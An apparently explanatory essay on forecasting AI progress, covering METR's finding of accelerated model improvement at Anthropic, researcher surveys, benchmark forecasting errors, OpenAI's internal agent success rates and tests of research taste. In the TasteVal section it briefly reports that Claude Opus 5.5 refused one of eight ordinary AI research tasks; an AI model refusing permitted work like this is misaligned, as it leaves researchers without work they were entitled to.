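In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well straight lines and accelerating curves fit four measures of capability. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration. It repeated the comparison on different sets of models, such as only those that set a record, to check that the result didn't depend on which models were included.

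The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff between August and October 2026. METR's main result, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

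If a forecaster in October 2025 had extended the earlier trend by a year, Anthropic's models would have reached the predicted score in a little over six months, around April 2026. The interval for that estimate runs from just over four months to eight.

METR's judgement was more cautious than its confidence interval. It thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the top of his range matches the bottom of METR's.

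The result calls for caution for several reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

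METR ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training computation faster than before. It attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% according to Infobae, to the company's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, progress could keep accelerating, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. METR saw no obvious obstacle to this in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

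Forecasters outside the companies may also see a change in the trend some months after it happens, because the public record of scores leaves out unreleased models. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, which excluded the newest unreleased models, put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, not a lasting change of pace.

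### What experts said instead

Nobody can check researchers' opinions about when machines will reach general ability until it arrives or the predicted dates pass, but we can see how much those opinions change between surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

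They also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016 and matched 49 sets of answers. In 2016, these researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, by 2062. Three years later, their date was 2076. With such a small sample, the change could easily be chance, but it is odd that the date moved 14 years further away while language models were improving quickly.

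Their expectations about particular achievements had moved the other way. In 2016 researchers expected a machine to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 a new group expected it by 2034. Researchers can consistently expect machines to pass individual tests sooner without expecting general ability sooner. People may also revise their views about a task when they see progress on it, without changing their more distant forecasts.

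The distant forecasts became earlier after ChatGPT appeared. The 2047 date in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from a survey in late 2023, was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before. Half of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But most of them had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

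The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the forecasts people give. Zhang and colleagues asked some people how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and asked others how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% or 90% likely. The second group's timelines were 57% shorter. Extrapolating from test scores has many faults, but two people who fit the same type of curve to the same scores will get the same date.

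### Why scores on new tests surprise people

The most common mistake in these records is expecting slow progress on a new test where machines score close to zero. Forecast dates are least certain on this flat part of the S-curve, and a low score can also mean that few people have worked on the test. When the Hypermind contest began, researchers had published MATH results for only a couple of models and methods. On LAMBADA, an earlier reading test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

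The MATH paper reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms. The reasoning was good, but it didn't imply that progress would be slow, because a new benchmark gives researchers a reason to look for better methods. Minerva combined several, including further training on mathematical text. A forecaster who extrapolates scores from model size has to allow for such improvements separately.

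People also start from the current score and adjust too little. A participant in the contest suspected that Hypermind made this worse by displaying the latest record next to the question. In the AI Digest survey, many of those who explained their low forecasts for Cybench said the tasks were hard and didn't mention how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores in computer security to avoid attention from regulators and the public.

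Many forecasters are also overconfident. Steinhardt thinks most beginners don't realise how wide a 95% interval needs to be. In 2022, he and the AI experts gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 score on MATH, about 80%, but he assigned a higher probability to a very high score.

Whether a forecast was right can also depend on the test's rules. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, far above the official record. The result didn't count because the contest banned calculators, so a forecast of 84% for that summer would have been marked wrong even though a machine had reached that score.

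### Which forecasts people remember

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. They underestimated progress on MATH, but in the same contest they overestimated progress on altered pictures, and in 2025 they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Surprising successes get more attention than slow progress. Developers may also stop reporting scores on a benchmark that isn't improving, leaving no result to compare with the forecast.

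Successful forecasts have a similar advantage, because commentators often extend lines on charts and people quote the forecasts that come true. Alberto drew his line just after a record had risen eighteenfold, when a steep forecast is most tempting. Knowing how often such forecasts work would require a list of all of them, including the failures. The same is true of the accurate chess graph from before 1993.

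Forecasters are also self-selected. In 2022 Steinhardt's impression was that experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did, but a year later he found the opposite. He thinks this is partly because experts who choose to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly because his first impression came from casual conversations. The AI Digest respondents had also chosen to take part, and most expected rapid progress. Even so, those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner.

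A tournament that fixes its questions in advance avoids much of this, because its organisers have to report the failures. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far found no link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and what they believe about long-term risks. The next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

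## Do high scores on many tests predict ability at real work?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how much of a job a machine can do. Testing many domains doesn't help if all the tests leave out the same thing, and most AI benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult. As Lee observes, their tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, one task often depends on another, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

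Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales fell in the north. A benchmark version of this task might consist of a clean spreadsheet and a question about which product lost the most revenue. At work, the analyst would have to find the right spreadsheet, notice that two branches had started to count refunds differently, perhaps ring them to ask why, and then work out whether sales had fallen at all.

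Benchmark makers have practical reasons to prefer tidy tasks. To run hundreds of tasks on dozens of models, they need every model to start from the same files and a computer to be able to mark the answers. This is as true in law and medicine as in programming, so a set of tests could cover ten domains and still contain only tidy tasks. Its scores could then rise quickly while machines improved much more slowly at untidy work.

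### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

A company can look for such a gap by recording how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) does this for the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

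Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
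| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader groups of tasks, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The figures for writing software are surprisingly low given that models had scored over 80% on SWE-bench Verified a year earlier. That benchmark consists of repairs to well-known public software, whereas OpenAI's systems are private and probably unlike anything in it.

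An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI explained the method in September, in an earlier report with the same main title. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It revised the method for the November report, so some details may have changed.

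Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably removes many of the untidy ones, such as a research plan whose quality nobody can judge yet. OpenAI's figures may therefore underrepresent such work, as benchmarks do, though to a lesser degree. High-level planning was also a tiny part of what agents did. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so many of the successes were joint efforts.

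OpenAI also warns that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are writing code to run finished models, with a 25% success rate, so the overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task. Between January and August, researchers used agents much more for monitoring and technical help. But they also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower the overall rate.

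### Naam's argument that the gap is widening

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes of human working time inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

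Naam blames the need to mark benchmarks mechanically, which favours clear-cut tasks. He doesn't think the forecasters were careless, since they had no data from real work at the time.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would mainly push the forecast date back by about 18 months, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

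OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The values in the table come from fitting the type of S-curve METR uses to the two rates for each month. Task lengths are set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
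| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon in October agrees with Naam's and had hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend. How quickly the gap is widening therefore depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. The 80% figures are less reliable here because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes.

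The two horizons could grow at such different rates if some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of tasks fail because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. An agent then has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. A better model would complete more of the long tasks but would still fail the 15%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

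Part of the gap may arise because METR bases the horizon on how long tasks take people, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster than the people it times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's software, the difference in speed could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three for the messiness of real work. Naam accepts the factor of ten but points out that the gap is larger. The specialist's time is the right baseline anyway for forecasting when machines will match OpenAI's researchers.

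### How strong are the replies?

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that OpenAI's tasks are unusually hard. Its researchers work on problems nobody has solved, and they give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Success could then rise slowly even if ability were rising fast, as a chess player who keeps entering stronger tournaments may keep winning half their games. But people also avoid giving agents work they expect to go wrong, which would make the success rate misleadingly high. OpenAI's data are consistent with either effect. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only some of the difference in difficulty.

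Success rates on real tasks are rising quickly, and agents are already useful at rates well below 80%. An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks saves an average of 83 minutes per task, so it is worth using whenever checking its work takes less time than that. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. However, TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

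Tools and habits may also lag behind the models. In September Fortune (2026) reported that a few OpenAI researchers were comfortable running many agents at once, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four at once. Slow habits can explain why agents haven't sped up research more, but they explain less well why agents fail at tasks researchers have already given them. Habits would contribute to those failures mainly if researchers wrote poor instructions or didn't give the agents the right files.

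Naam's evidence shows that a benchmark horizon of a working week does not mean an agent can take over a week of a researcher's job. His evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it covers only a few months at one company and depends on the choice of 80%.

### Two tests of research taste

Researchers use "research taste" to mean judgement about which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's researchers think theirs is still better than AI's, though one of them doubted that this would last. Two tests published in 2026 have nearly the same name but give very different impressions of AI's research taste.

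*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an AI research problem, such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposes an experiment, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then proposes the next experiment. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model's own programming skill should not affect how well it does. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, over at most five days.

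Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

where both times are for reaching the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. Its result covers seven of the eight tasks, because it refused to do the other one.

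The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that always scores about 5% higher than the expert reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40, so its multiplier is 2.

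The choice between these measures can move a forecast by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that choosing experiments on their eight tasks is like choosing them at a leading AI company.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research proposals before anyone has run an experiment. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

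The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Almost every other model scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

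Some of the models' difficulty may have little to do with judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, when their judgements were not selected for confidence.

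The results of TasteVal and TASTE are compatible because the tests require different abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for TasteVal that give quick feedback and have results that are easy to check, so a model whose experiment fails can try another idea. On TASTE, the model gets no feedback, and its mark depends on expert opinion because nobody knows which proposal would have led to better research. A forecaster who treated TasteVal as a measure of research taste in general would conclude that machines passed human experts in 2026, while one who used TASTE would see hardly any progress to extrapolate.

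A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), also found that models with no experiment to guide them fell well short of human researchers. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding the general directions a field was taking, but worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people went on to try. This standard has its own weakness, because a good idea that nobody happened to publish would count against the model.

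### A test of paid professional work

Some testers try to get closer to real work by using tasks people are paid to do. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test from Artificial Analysis, a model answers questions about real spreadsheets and reports. One question is how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, spent on medical transport. The model first has to decide which figures in the expenditure reports are relevant. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

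Requiring five correct answers measures reliability well, but the score is not comparable with one from a test that allows one attempt. With one attempt, Astra would still score 62.5% if it always got the same questions wrong, but it would score 91% if all the questions were equally hard for it, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625.

AA-AnalystAgent partly avoids the problem with tidy tasks, because finding the right figures in a pile of documents is a large part of an analyst's job. But the test supplies the questions and documents, and each question has a checkable answer. It therefore doesn't measure whether a model can clarify a request with a client or recognise that a question is the wrong one.

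Developers are also starting to train models for such tests. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI designed Astra for jobs such as building valuation workbooks and drafting investment memos, and trained it to follow templates that professionals supply. Astra also scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of projects in consulting, finance and design. This training is less of a problem than specialising for chess, because employers want models that can follow their templates. But it still makes the score a worse guide to how well the model would do work it wasn't trained for.

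Hong's study for Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard for employees, is useful because it used the organisation's own work instead of published questions. Employers could repeat such trials with new tasks every few months, which would make it hard for developers to train models for them. But a rise in the success rate may then mean only that the latest tasks were easier, so forecasters would also need people to do them for comparison.
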